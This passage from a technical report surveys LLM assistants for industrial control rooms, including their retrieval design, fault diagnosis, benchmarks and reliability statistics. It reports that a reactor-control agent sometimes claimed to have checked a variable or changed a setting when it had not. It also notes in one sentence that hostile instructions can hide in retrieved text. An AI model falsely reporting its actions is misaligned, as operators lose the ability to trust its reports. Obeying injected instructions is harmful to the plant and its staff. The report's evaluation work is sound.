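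The Texas rig also illustrates a less obvious mix-up, between forecasts and current conditions. Its prompt contains forecasts from a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the equipment. In the one exchange the paper prints, the rig was idle, and the forecasts described its state after a power increase that the user had asked about. The model, GPT-4o, compared the two and wrote that the heaters "are not operating at the required power level". Nothing was wrong with the heaters, because nobody had turned the power up yet. The reply also repeated the twin's forecast of 5.33 kW of heating without a margin of error, although the true figure was 5 kW. The paper credits the model with the stepwise control procedure mentioned earlier, but the printed reply only advises moving the rod gradually.

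### Writing the reply and attaching its sources

The model can still omit a condition even when it has the right passage. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed this at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*. GPT-4o searched the procedures as it took a simulated reactor through a trip and a restart, which involved 26 steps and 66 actions. Over 100 runs, the completion rate was 66.12% with a single agent (one instance of the model that plans and acts) and 78.46% with three agents, one of which had to approve each plan. The paper defines the rate as the share of successful runs, but 100 runs would give a whole-number percentage, so the figures are probably the average share of the task completed per run.

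Failures were concentrated in the second half of the sequence, where the steps depend most on one another. According to the paper, the single agent failed mainly because, as the conversation grew, it lost constraints it had retrieved earlier. Similarly, the reply to an operator's tenth follow-up question may no longer reflect the valve condition from the first. The software can prevent this by storing the conditions outside the conversation and supplying them with each question. The approving agent caught some bad plans but sometimes rejected plan after plan until the run stalled. All 200 runs used the same scenario.

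A reply can also draw on the model's training instead of the documents. Schefels and colleagues put false statements in a text, such as that Paris is the capital of Germany, and then asked models about them. Sometimes the reply followed the document, sometimes it gave the correct fact, and sometimes the model declined to answer. Those were small models from 2023, and current ones may do better, but the test is easy to repeat. Plant staff can change one limit in a test copy of a procedure and see whether the reply changes with it. If it doesn't, the assistant may report the limit that most plants use instead of the plant's own.

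Attaching sources makes such errors easier to find. In the CERN design, every retrieved passage carries a document identifier, a version and a timestamp, which the operator sees with the answer. When software copies these details from the index, the operator can rely on them to identify the text that went into the prompt. If the model writes the citation itself, it can cite the wrong page or invent one. Even with a correct citation, the reply may not agree with the source. It may cite revision 5 and still leave out the valve, which is the reason for the "answer with source only" ruling.

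### Abstaining when the material runs out

Instructing the model to report when it has no answer is a weak safeguard, because the same process generates both the report and the answers. A firmer safeguard is for the surrounding software to trigger that response when no passage scores above a set similarity threshold, the document has expired, the reading is too old, or two sources conflict.

The trigger has to stop the reply. For decisions about which guard to send, one version of the Chalmers system searched a log of past cases and ignored any that scored below 0.4 for similarity. The model still made its decision without those examples. *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean reactor agent that departs further from this rule. When a planned step fails a check and the manual contains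 nothing relevant, the LLM writes a replacement step. The new step has to pass the checks again, but one of those checks relies partly on an LLM. An operator should at least be able to tell which steps the model wrote and which came from the manual. For an action that could do serious harm, the assistant should stop and name someone to call.

In the same paper, the agent checks equipment and plant conditions again just before each step, because a plan that was valid when the model wrote it may no longer be valid when the operator carries it out. Kim and colleagues tried this on three scenarios they constructed, one without a problem and one for each kind of failed check.

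Assistants also abstain when they shouldn't. When asked about manuals that the testers had loaded, the German models sometimes refused to answer, saying they lacked the information. A stricter rule for when to abstain produces more of these refusals, and operators who get them often will probably stop asking.

### Three ways to divide the work

Designs differ mainly in how much they leave to the model.

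| Task | Model answers from retrieved text | Model calls tools | Separate program finds the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting current readings | Not available, or placed in the prompt | Functions, when the model calls them | Diagnostic program |
| Calculating | Model | Functions | Diagnostic program |
| Finding the cause of a fault | Model | Model, or a function it calls | Diagnostic program |
| Wording the reply | Model | Model | Model |

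The first design suits questions whose answer is written down somewhere, and document search tools such as NIVA are close to it. The Columbus trial tested a crude version of this design. Participants put four questions about the module's onboard software to models on their own laptops, and a member of the flight control team compared the replies with an expert's answers. Of the 155 statements in the replies, 59 were correct, 60 were false and 36 were irrelevant. The share of correct statements ranged from 26% to 49% depending on the question. Schefels and colleagues attribute these results to the use of untuned, off-the-shelf models, and the figures are weak evidence of how a current model would perform with the same manuals. The German centre has since moved on to METIS, an assistant built from several specialised agents. According to Silicon Saxony's *DLR AI assistance for future deep space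 astronautical missions*, METIS is still a ground prototype that its developers have tested on a Columbus simulator.

In the second design, the model no longer supplies readings or does arithmetic itself, but it still has to call the right function and report the result accurately. Lee, Kim and Yu (2025), in *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor*, connected an LLM to a training simulator of a small reactor. In the first test, people and the system each heated up the reactor ten times, and the system was more consistent and about 7% faster. In the second, the system followed a written procedure for lowering and raising power, and asked the user to confirm each step. It occasionally reported checking a variable or changing a setting when it had not. It carried out the action when told to again, but the user first had to notice the error.

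In the pump example, this failure would occur if the assistant replied that the discharge valve is shut when no function had read the valve. The operator can't detect this from the wording, but the software records every function call, so it can detect the failure and block any reading that didn't come from a call.

In the third Korean test, a neural network diagnosed a steam line break, and the LLM started to cool the reactor down. The cool-down did not succeed, which Lee and colleagues attributed to the simulator's limits. Each test used one scenario.

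The CERN assistant would combine the designs by searching documents, calling functions for readings and alarm histories, and taking the severity of an incident from a separate classifier that the LLM can't override. It would start with read-only access. Later, operators could trigger a few pre-approved commands after seeing what each would do, and fixed software would block any command that didn't fit the equipment's state. The paper contains a test plan but no results, so for now it is evidence only of careful design. Any text an assistant reads, including documents, log entries and users' messages, can contain hostile instructions, so such systems need tight limits on their sources and permissions.

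### PRO-AID and the separate diagnosis

Argonne's PRO-AID, the diagnostic program from the first section, relies on equations that hold as long as the equipment is healthy. As a simplified example, suppose three flow meters sit one after another on a pipe without branches. They should all show the same flow, so the differences

r₁₂ = F₁ − F₂, r₁₃ = F₁ − F₃, r₂₃ = F₂ − F₃

should stay close to zero. Engineers call these differences residuals. If the first meter drifts, r₁₂ and r₁₃ move away from zero and r₂₃ does not. If the second drifts, r₁₂ and r₂₃ move. Each fault leaves its own pattern, and the program finds the fault by comparing the observed pattern with the stored ones. PRO-AID's real equations are balances of mass, momentum and energy. They also let it calculate "virtual sensors", which are values for quantities that no instrument measures.

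Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, connected PRO-AID to GPT-4 and tested the combination on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. The facility's staff added 10 °C to the output of one thermocouple on a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five residuals were active, and their pattern matched only a fault in that thermocouple. PRO-AID is designed to wait until a deviation is large enough to stand out from measurement noise, so an operator who asked during that minute would not have got the diagnosis.

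A symbolic engine sits between PRO-AID and the model. It stores a graph of the links between residuals, faults, components and sensors, and selects what goes into the prompt. Nuclear Engineering International's *LLMs and fault diagnosis* explains that the model can query the engine when the operator needs more information. In the test, GPT-4 named the right fault, listed the sensors involved and explained that the other faults would have activated different residuals.

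This arrangement reduces what the model can get wrong, because it does not have to find the cause, solve the equations or remember how the plant is connected. Software could also check, before the operator sees the reply, that the stored pattern for the fault contains the residuals the reply lists. This check isn't possible with the neural network in the Korean system, which outputs the name of a fault without a reason. A model asked to explain that diagnosis would have to supply the reason itself.

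According to an Argonne press release quoted by Enlit World, the symbolic engine constrains the model's output, "which acts to eliminate hallucinations". The paper does not support such a strong claim. The engine restricts what GPT-4 receives, but GPT-4 still writes the sentences. When the testers asked about a healthy thermocouple nearby, GPT-4 wrote that the sensor's readings were becoming less consistent over time, then concluded that it was operating normally. Dave and colleagues count this answer as correct, and its conclusion is right, but an operator who read the first half would still have reason to send someone to inspect a working sensor.

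The diagnosis can also be ambiguous. If the pipe in the simplified example leaks between the first and second meters, the first shows more flow than the other two, which agree with each other. A first meter that reads too high produces the same pattern, so telling a leak from a bad meter takes another measurement, such as pressure. According to Argonne National Laboratory, PRO-AID now lists candidate faults in order of probability. The model then has to preserve that order and the uncertainty, because an operator could easily mistake a fluent paragraph about the first candidate for a confirmed diagnosis.

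The diagnosis and its explanation also depend on the program's description of the plant. Argonne now uses a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, to draft this description from the piping diagram. If the draft omits a valve, the program may give a wrong diagnosis and an explanation that supports it. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) also uses language models to build the diagnostic model, but from written documentation. Its agent classified 60 test queries with high accuracy and called its tools reliably. Someone who knows the plant should still compare any such model with the equipment as built.

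The published test of GPT-4's explanations covers one injected fault and did not measure whether operators understood them better. Argonne has used PRO-AID more widely, with data from two US nuclear utilities and in studies with plant operators on a full simulator, but it reports no separate results for the language model. A diagnosis also does not determine what operators should do next. With suitable sensors, PRO-AID might trace the pump trip to low pressure in the shared inlet pipe, but the condition for starting the standby pump is in the procedure, so the plant would also need document retrieval.

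### When fixed rules are enough

In the other half of the Chalmers thesis, Lindberg and Christiansson examine whether a control room needs a language model at all. They wrote a set of fixed rules for sending guards to alarms. For example, panic alarms come first, and other alarms go to the fastest free guard with the right keys. They compared the rules with several ways of using an LLM, in three simulated scenarios of 100 alarms and 30 guards, with two runs of each. The table also gives the scores for the chat questions.

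| Method | Mean time until a guard arrives | Actions the simulator rejected | Chat score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 10.3 minutes | 2.3% | 0.69 |
| LLM with instructions only | 15.7 minutes | 18.9% | 0.66 |
| LLM with instructions and worked examples | 13.3 minutes | 1.8% | 0.66 |
| LLM with retrieved cases or answers | 13.8 minutes | 14.4% | 0.81 |
| LLM with worked examples and only the relevant building | Not tested | Not tested | 0.82 |

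The rules got guards to alarms fastest, at no cost per decision, and gave the same result each time. The LLM with worked examples had the fewest rejected actions, but under heavier load it kept pulling guards away from alarms they were about to reach. Although each order was valid, some alarms never got a guard. With 300 alarms, the rules resolved 289 and the LLM with retrieved cases resolved 292. The thesis gives a programming error in the rules' queue as the suspected cause of the rules' shortfall.

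In the chat, the rules matched patterns in the guard's wording. They worked well for questions such as "where's the alarm panel?" but badly for those that fitted no category. For example, when a guard asked what to watch for on arrival, the reply included the building's access code. The language model handled such questions better, provided the software had first selected the right building.

The thesis includes no significance tests, and no operators took part in the comparison. A Claude model wrote the questions and reference answers for the chat, and another Claude model scored the replies, which may have favoured answers in a language model's style. Newer models have since overtaken the open LLMs that made the decisions, so the gap in arrival times might be smaller today. But where a written rule already gives the right answer, as with the discharge valve, a better model can at best match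 it.

For the pump, this suggests using the language model only to recognise what the operator is asking for. Operators will ask for the start conditions in dozens of ways, some of them misspelt, and a model is good at recognising requests that mean the same thing. Fixed software can then fetch the revision in force, read the valve position and display both. If operators ask only a handful of such questions, the plant could give each question a button and do without the model.

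## Testing how reliable the answers are

Before operators start using the assistant, the plant needs to know how often the assistant's answers are wrong, and on which questions. The project team's own trial questions are a poor guide, because the team knows what is in the index and tends to use the same words as the documents. An operator on the night shift may call the pump by its nickname and leave out important details of the situation.

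### What to test

A reply can be true in every sentence and still leave out the valve condition, so testers need to grade several qualities separately.

| Quality | How to test it | A failure in the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Compare each statement with the source | The reply names the wrong valve |
| Completeness | Compare the reply with a list of everything it must contain | The reply leaves out the valve condition |
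| Agreement with the site's own procedure | Ask about points where the site differs from common practice or from an older revision | The reply follows revision 4 |
| Consistency | Ask the same question many times, in several wordings | The valve condition appears in eight replies out of ten |
| Abstention | Remove the relevant document from a test copy and ask again | The assistant lists start conditions anyway |

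The people who maintain the procedure should write the list of required contents before anyone sees a reply, because a grader can overlook omissions in a fluent reply. The abstention test also needs questions that the assistant can answer, because otherwise an assistant that refused everything would get full marks.

A single average score across all this is of little use. An assistant that omits the valve condition in one reply out of fifty, and makes no other mistake, scores 98%. Testers should count such omissions separately and trace each to the stage that caused it.

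### Emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLMs can carry out complete emergency procedures. The team at Beihang University in China built a software cockpit for two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. The model acts as the pilot who monitors the instruments and works the switches while a colleague flies. It does both through function calls, and the simulated aircraft responds according to its handbook. For example, an electrical fire goes out only after the model completes the steps the handbook requires.

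The benchmark's 73 tasks are variations on 12 emergencies. Each task has goals for the final state of the aircraft, some of them marked as critical. The benchmark also has 259 safety constraints, which apply throughout a run. One forbids opening the Cessna's cabin vents before an electrical fire is out, and closing them later does not cancel the violation. A run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal and breaks no constraint.

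Before finalizing the tasks, Yuan and colleagues tested each one with two programs. The program that did nothing had to score zero, and the one that followed the handbook had to score full marks without a violation. A plant can easily copy this step to find test questions that a useless reply would pass or a correct reply would fail.

Twelve models each attempted every task three times, for a total of 2,628 runs. The fourth column below is the cube of the second, and shows the share of tasks a model would have passed all three times if its failures had occurred at random.

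| Model | Runs that succeeded safely | Tasks passed in all three runs | Expected if failures were random | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 38% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 21% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 20% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 15% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 10% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% | 10% | 90.0% |
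| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.2% | 8.2% | 2% | 85.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 2% | 86.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.4% | 11.0% | 1% | 81.3% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 2.7% | 1% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.7% | 5.5% | 1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | under 1% | 79.9% |

Of the 1,604 failed runs, 1,068 reached all the critical goals but left other steps undone. Another 516 missed a critical goal, and only 20 completed the task but broke a safety constraint. The most common failure is hard for operators to catch because the process appears to be recovering, so they have little reason to look for a missing step.

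GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, succeeded in 159 of its 219 runs. If its failures had struck at random, its chance of passing any given task three times would have been

0.726 × 0.726 × 0.726 ≈ 0.38,

or about 28 tasks out of 73. It actually passed 39. Those 39 tasks account for 117 of its successes, so on the other 34 tasks it succeeded in only 42 of 102 runs, or 41%. In other words, its failures gather in particular tasks. It succeeded in every run on an engine fire in the Cessna, but in only one of 12 runs on an engine fire in the Piper. Someone who knew only the overall figure of 72.6% would trust it too little with the first fire and far too much with the second.

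A plant can repeat each test question to find out which ones the assistant answers reliably enough for operators to be allowed to ask. Three repeats are too few, because an assistant that gets a question right 80% of the time has about an even chance of getting it right three times in a row.

Yuan and colleagues looked for causes in 557 failed runs by four of the models. The most common problem, in 54% of them, was inconsistency, such as leaving out a step that the same model had carried out in another run of the same emergency. In 39%, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook, and many of these reasons sound sensible. For the Piper engine fire, the handbook requires the cowl flap, which lets cooling air out of the engine compartment, to be open. Three of the four models closed it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's stated purpose was to starve the fire of oxygen.

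In each of four emergencies, at least three of the four models shared a mistaken reason. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of runs on the tasks from those emergencies, compared with 80% on a set that was equally hard for the weakest models. A stronger model thus helps less where general knowledge conflicts with the rule for the particular machine, so agreement with the site's procedure needs separate tests. For example, many pumps have a check valve that prevents reverse flow. A model may therefore treat the discharge valve condition as unnecessary and leave it out, even though the plant wrote it for a pump without a check valve.

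The models in these trials had to recall the procedures because they had no handbook text and could not search for a checklist. The results therefore do not measure how an assistant with retrieval would perform. Such an assistant would probably make fewer of the reasoned mistakes, but it might still skip steps, as the Korean reactor agent did when it lost conditions it had already retrieved. The models also acted on the aircraft themselves, which is harder than answering a question.

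A knowledge test would have been a poor substitute. Six of the models also answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions on aviation and got between 74% and 89% right. Qwen3.5-397B scored about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on these questions, but succeeded less than half as often in the cockpit. A supplier's score on an industry quiz is therefore weak evidence that its assistant will give every step of a procedure.

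### How many tests a claimed error rate needs

Suppose the plant wants to claim that the assistant gives a wrong answer less than once in 1,000 questions. If the true error rate is *p* and the test questions are independent of one another, the chance of getting through *n* of them without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To make the claim at 95% confidence, the plant needs so many error-free tests that an assistant with an error rate of exactly *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

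(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

| Claimed error rate | Error-free independent tests needed |
|---|---|
| Under 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Under 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If one answer is wrong, it takes about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. A supplier who reports no errors in fifty questions can claim only that the rate is below about 6%.

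Real questions are not independent. Thirty wordings of the question about the standby pump all depend on the same passage. If revision 4 is in the index, most of the thirty replies will be wrong together, and if only revision 5 is there, most will be right together. The later wordings therefore add much less information than the first. A correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss:

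effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where *m* is the number of questions about each procedure and *ρ* runs from 0, if their results are unrelated, to 1, if they always agree. Take 3,000 questions made up of 30 wordings for each of 100 procedures. With *ρ* at 0.5, they are worth about 194 independent tests, which support an error rate under about 1 in 65. With *ρ* at 1, they are worth 100 and support a rate under 3%. A test without errors also gives the plant no way to estimate *ρ*, so it has to choose a cautious value.

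The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones operators will ask, including in the minutes after a trip. The count starts again when the supplier replaces the model, because the earlier results came from a different system.

For a narrow task, the plant can avoid much of this problem by testing every case. If fixed software fetches the start conditions for 200 pumps, testers can check all 200 against the controlled copies. They then need statistics only for how reliably the language model recognises what the operator is asking for. An open-ended question such as "why did the pump trip?" has no complete list of cases to test, and a plant is unlikely ever to collect 3,000 independent tests for rare faults. These limits are a practical reason for the stricter rulings on explanations and recommendations.

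### Who should grade the replies

Having experts grade these thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so developers often use software to compare each reply with one that a person wrote. This works badly when a small difference in wording changes what people do. For example, "Start the standby pump when the discharge valve is shut" and "Start the standby pump when the discharge valve is open" each have six words if "the", "when" and "is" are left out, and five of the six are the same. A common measure that counts shared words gives them a similarity of 5/6, or 83%, although the second instruction could leave the equipment without cooling.

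*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) compared several such measures with other ways of grading. Nine LLMs played the air traffic controller on a real sightseeing flight by a Cessna around San Francisco Bay, receiving the pilot's 36 transmissions one at a time and replying to each. They were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six smaller open models (Qwen2.5 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B). Stronger models exist now, and the open ones were already old, so the comparison between grading methods matters more here than the models' scores.

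Another model, GPT-5.5, graded a selection of the replies from 1 to 5. On average they scored about 4.1 for brevity and for the correct use of callsigns, the names controllers use for aircraft, but only about 2.1 for giving the right instruction. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 2.86 on the last of these. These grades overstate how well the models did, because Ghazanfari and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 only the replies most similar to the real controller's. On the other hand, the models had no radar picture or live weather, which no wording of the prompt could make up for.

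The similarity scores did not reflect most of this. When the researchers added a transcript of a different flight to the prompt as an example, eight of the nine models produced replies closer to the human controller's words, but the judge's overall grades did not improve measurably. The models had picked up a controller's style without getting measurably better at choosing instructions.

A measure based on embeddings, the same kind of vectors that retrieval uses, had almost no relation to the judge's grade for a single reply (rank correlation 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Air traffic control messages all resemble one another, whether they are right or wrong. ROUGE-L, which rewards the same words in the same order, reached a correlation of about 0.5 for single replies and 0.93 for ranking whole models. A plant could use ROUGE-L to notice that a new version of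 its assistant is worse, but not to confirm that an individual answer is right.

A language model as judge does better, but it also needs checking. A human expert regraded 180 of the replies and agreed fairly well with the judge, GPT-5.5, on which were better (a rank correlation of 0.67), but scored them almost a point higher overall. The expert could see the judge's grades, which probably increased the agreement, and no second expert took part. A plant can use a strict automatic judge to pick out replies for a person to read, but that person should grade them without seeing the judge's grades.

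Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, tests AI agents against an existing standard for people. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project adapted the five-month basic course that NATS gives to trainee controllers, which is based on requirements from the UK regulator. An AI agent can practise on about 30 simulated exercises. For the assessment, it controls traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers have not seen. Instructors watch, grade each competency on a four-point scale and write down their reasons. A certified assessor then decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each competency, and it must be satisfactory in all of them to pass.

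Carvell and colleagues tested two agents, neither of them a language model. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers, and Falcon uses optimisation to search for efficient flight paths. In January 2025 both were unsatisfactory in nearly everything. Hawk was tested again in August, after its developers acted on the written comments. It was then satisfactory in controlling, planning and coordination, but it still failed on safety.

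The assessor gave that grade because Hawk issued one unsafe clearance and failed six times to *ensure* separation, although it kept the aircraft far enough apart throughout. NATS teaches controllers to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows or a pilot responds late. A test that only counted near misses would have passed Hawk. This matters for any test of advice, because advice to start the standby pump without checking the discharge valve is bad even if the valve happens to be shut.

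Expert grading can be reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded exercises, some performed by trainees and some by the agents. Agreement among their grades was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they were as consistent in grading the agents as in grading the trainees. A plant could test an assistant the same way, using its existing operator-training scenarios and instructors and keeping some scenarios hidden from the assistant's developers.

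Passing such an exam would still be weaker evidence of competence for a language model than for a person. The examiners assume that a trainee who handles one conflict well can handle a similar one. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the two engine fires suggest that this assumption does not hold for models. An assistant therefore needs to be tested on more scenarios than a trainee, including ones that would seem too easy for a person.

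### A plan for the tests

Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, present a framework from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States for checking that a test plan has no gaps. It divides the work into four phases: preparing the data, developing the model, deploying the system and monitoring it. In each phase, evaluators carry out verification (checking that the system is built correctly), validation (checking that it does what its users need) and benchmarking (comparing it with other systems or earlier versions). Each of these has an automated and a human method in every phase, which makes 24 combinations in all.

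For the pump assistant, verifying the data includes checking that the conversion to text preserved the start conditions, and validating it includes checking that the documents cover the questions operators ask at night. At deployment, software can run the full set of test questions while operators try the assistant on real tasks. These trials also require measuring what the operators do with the answers.

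Boring and colleagues consider human evaluation essential in several situations, including when outputs are for safety-critical use, when no objective measure can establish whether an answer is correct, when faults appear only in certain contexts, and when plausible replies hide a lack of knowledge. When the laboratory evaluated MIRACLE, a small language model for nuclear documents, the automated and human measures did not always agree.

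GAINE does not require every plant to fill all 24 boxes. A minor update to a well-tested assistant may need only a few, and the effort should match the risk. The framework sets no specific measures or pass marks, so two plants could both follow it and test to very different standards. It is mainly useful for finding gaps in a test plan, such as when a team has compared three models carefully but never checked the documents.

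### Asking the same question again

Testers can compare an assistant's replies with a known answer, but an operator usually doesn't have one. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes simple ways to estimate how uncertain a model is about a reply. The user can ask the same question again, preferably in other words, and compare the replies. They can also ask the model how confident it is, or what further information it would need.

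The researchers, also at Idaho National Laboratory, tried this with an in-house assistant based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They first asked it in three ways what trash racks do in a nuclear plant. The replies agreed that these screens keep debris out of the water intake. The replies were 85% to 88% similar by a measure that counts words, barely more than the two contradictory sentences about the pump.

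The second question was about the stiffness of Inconel 690, a nickel alloy. The assistant gave 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals, all reasonable values at room temperature. None of the replies mentioned that stiffness depends on temperature, although it falls to 125.5 gigapascals at 2,000 °F. The assistant correctly named temperature when the researchers asked what mattered most for this value, but only someone who suspected that something was missing would have asked.

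The third question was how stress affects the time operators need to act. All three replies stated that stress slows people down, but none mentioned that some kinds of acute stress make people act faster and commit more errors.

Agreement between replies therefore shows only that the model is consistent. *AeroCopilotBench* gives some idea of how many errors repetition can reveal. In 88% of the cases where GPT-5.6 Sol left out a required step, it had carried out that step in another run of the same task, so comparing the runs would usually have exposed the gap. For GLM-5.1 the figure was only 44%. Repetition will not reveal the error if an assistant draws on revision 4, because it will leave out the valve condition every time.

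A tester should start a new conversation for each version of a question. Lybeck and colleagues asked all versions in one conversation, as an ordinary user would, and they acknowledge that earlier replies may have influenced later ones. For operating questions, the software should compare the conditions and numbers in the replies instead of the wording, and abstain if any condition or number differs. It could ask the question five times in the background, which would add a few seconds to the operator's wait.

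An assistant's stated confidence needs a separate check. Testers can collect all the replies for which it reported 90% confidence and count how many were right. If only 70% were right, operators should not see the 90% figure.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Models differ greatly in how often they guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of difficult factual questions in which a model has no documents or tools and may decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs it on new models and reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

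wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of holding back or giving a partial answer, on the questions it did not get right. It was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, according to the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

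A model that knows a lot can still have a high rate of guessing when it cannot answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 got 79% right and had the best net score, 67. If the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, as its scale implies, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly everything. The very small model LFM3-1.7B guessed on only 8% of the questions it could not answer correctly.

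The scoring rule determines which of these models looks better. As Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out, a test that rewards right answers and does not penalise wrong ones encourages developers to build models that always guess. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention none, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model that has a chance *c* of being right gains by answering only if

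c − k × (1 − c) > 0, that is, c > k / (1 + k).

With *k* at 1, answering raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. If a plant considers a wrong start condition nine times as bad as no answer, it should set *k* at 9 and want an answer only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Fable 5.2 would then score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than the zero it would get for never answering. The plant should therefore choose *k* for each type of question before it compares models.

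Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series, first gave a rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Those figures come from OpenAI's own evaluation. A buyer who compared the 2% with the 59% would conclude that the newer model was far worse. A rate in a supplier's brochure means little without the questions, the scoring rule and the documents the model could use.

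Even a well-defined rate from *AA-Omniscience* gives only a hint of how often an assistant with retrieval will guess. The model has less need to guess when it is given the right passage, and the surrounding software may block replies that have no supporting passage. The plant has to measure guessing with its own documents by removing some from a test copy, then recording how often the assistant answers questions the remaining documents don't cover and how often it declines to answer questions they do cover.

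Some questions should have no answer in the documents but a close match that the search will return. For example, testers can remove the procedure for pump 2B and leave the one for pump 2A, which has the same headings and nearly the same conditions. If they remove everything about cooling pumps, the search returns little and the assistant can easily abstain.

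## Designing the exchange between operator and assistant

An assistant that passes its tests can still give a correct answer in a form that the operator misreads, or at a moment when the operator can't attend to it. Its designers therefore have to decide when operators should look at a display instead of asking the assistant, how to lay out a reply, and what should happen to a reply when an alarm sounds.

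### Asking or looking

A control-room display shows dozens of values at once. An operator checking the discharge valve there may also notice that the pressure in the inlet pipe is falling. If the operator asks an assistant about the valve, the reply covers only the valve. Each new reply pushes the last one up the screen, so an operator who wants to compare six readings has to remember them or scroll back.

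Asking can save a lot of searching, though. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries used either a dashboard of charts and tables or a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Both drew on the same simulated factory data. The easiest task was to find the day in May with the highest consumption. A harder one was to choose the cutting machines that would benefit most from an automatic power-down feature. The hardest was to assign three specialist crews to three machines from different families, using 16 kinds of information.

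| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the day | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Choose cutting machines | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Assign three crews | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

Only the differences on the easiest task were statistically reliable. On the other two, neither interface had a clear advantage in accuracy or speed.

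After each task, the managers also rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that covers factors such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Those with the chatbot reported a lower workload on all three tasks. This advantage shrank by a little over half as the tasks became harder but remained reliable in the analysis by Figliè and colleagues, although they write that it disappeared. On the hardest task, the chatbot made the work feel easier without making the decisions measurably better. Operators' reports that an assistant reduces their strain are therefore little evidence of how often their decisions are right.

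Some of the chatbot's speed may come from the experiment's use of written tasks, which users could paste into the chat, whereas an operator with a tripped pump would have to write the question. Of the chatbot's 64 users, 29 pasted some of the task text, and they took about a minute less per task, on average, than the others.

The experiment's conditions also differed from those in a control room. The managers worked unsupervised on data frozen at one moment, so the situation could not worsen while they were thinking. Managers who decide where to send a crew over the next three days may also use a chatbot differently from an operator who has ten minutes. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the effects of difficulty can't be separated from those of practice and fatigue. The harder tasks had no single right solution, so their scores measure agreement with a formula the researchers chose.

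In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people, most of them computer science students, a chatbot and a dashboard, and interviewed them afterwards. When speed mattered, 15 said they would choose the chatbot, three the dashboard and two both. When they needed to be confident, 18 said they would choose the dashboard, two both and none the chatbot alone.

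The interviews help to explain the second result. One participant felt more confident with the raw data in view, and another would not believe the chatbot without knowing whether it used retrieval. Some repeated a question to see whether the answer changed. One participant zoomed in on a machine in the dashboard and could not find the way back, but another pointed out that a dashboard helps when you do not yet know what to ask, which is the position of an operator whose pump is slowly wearing out.

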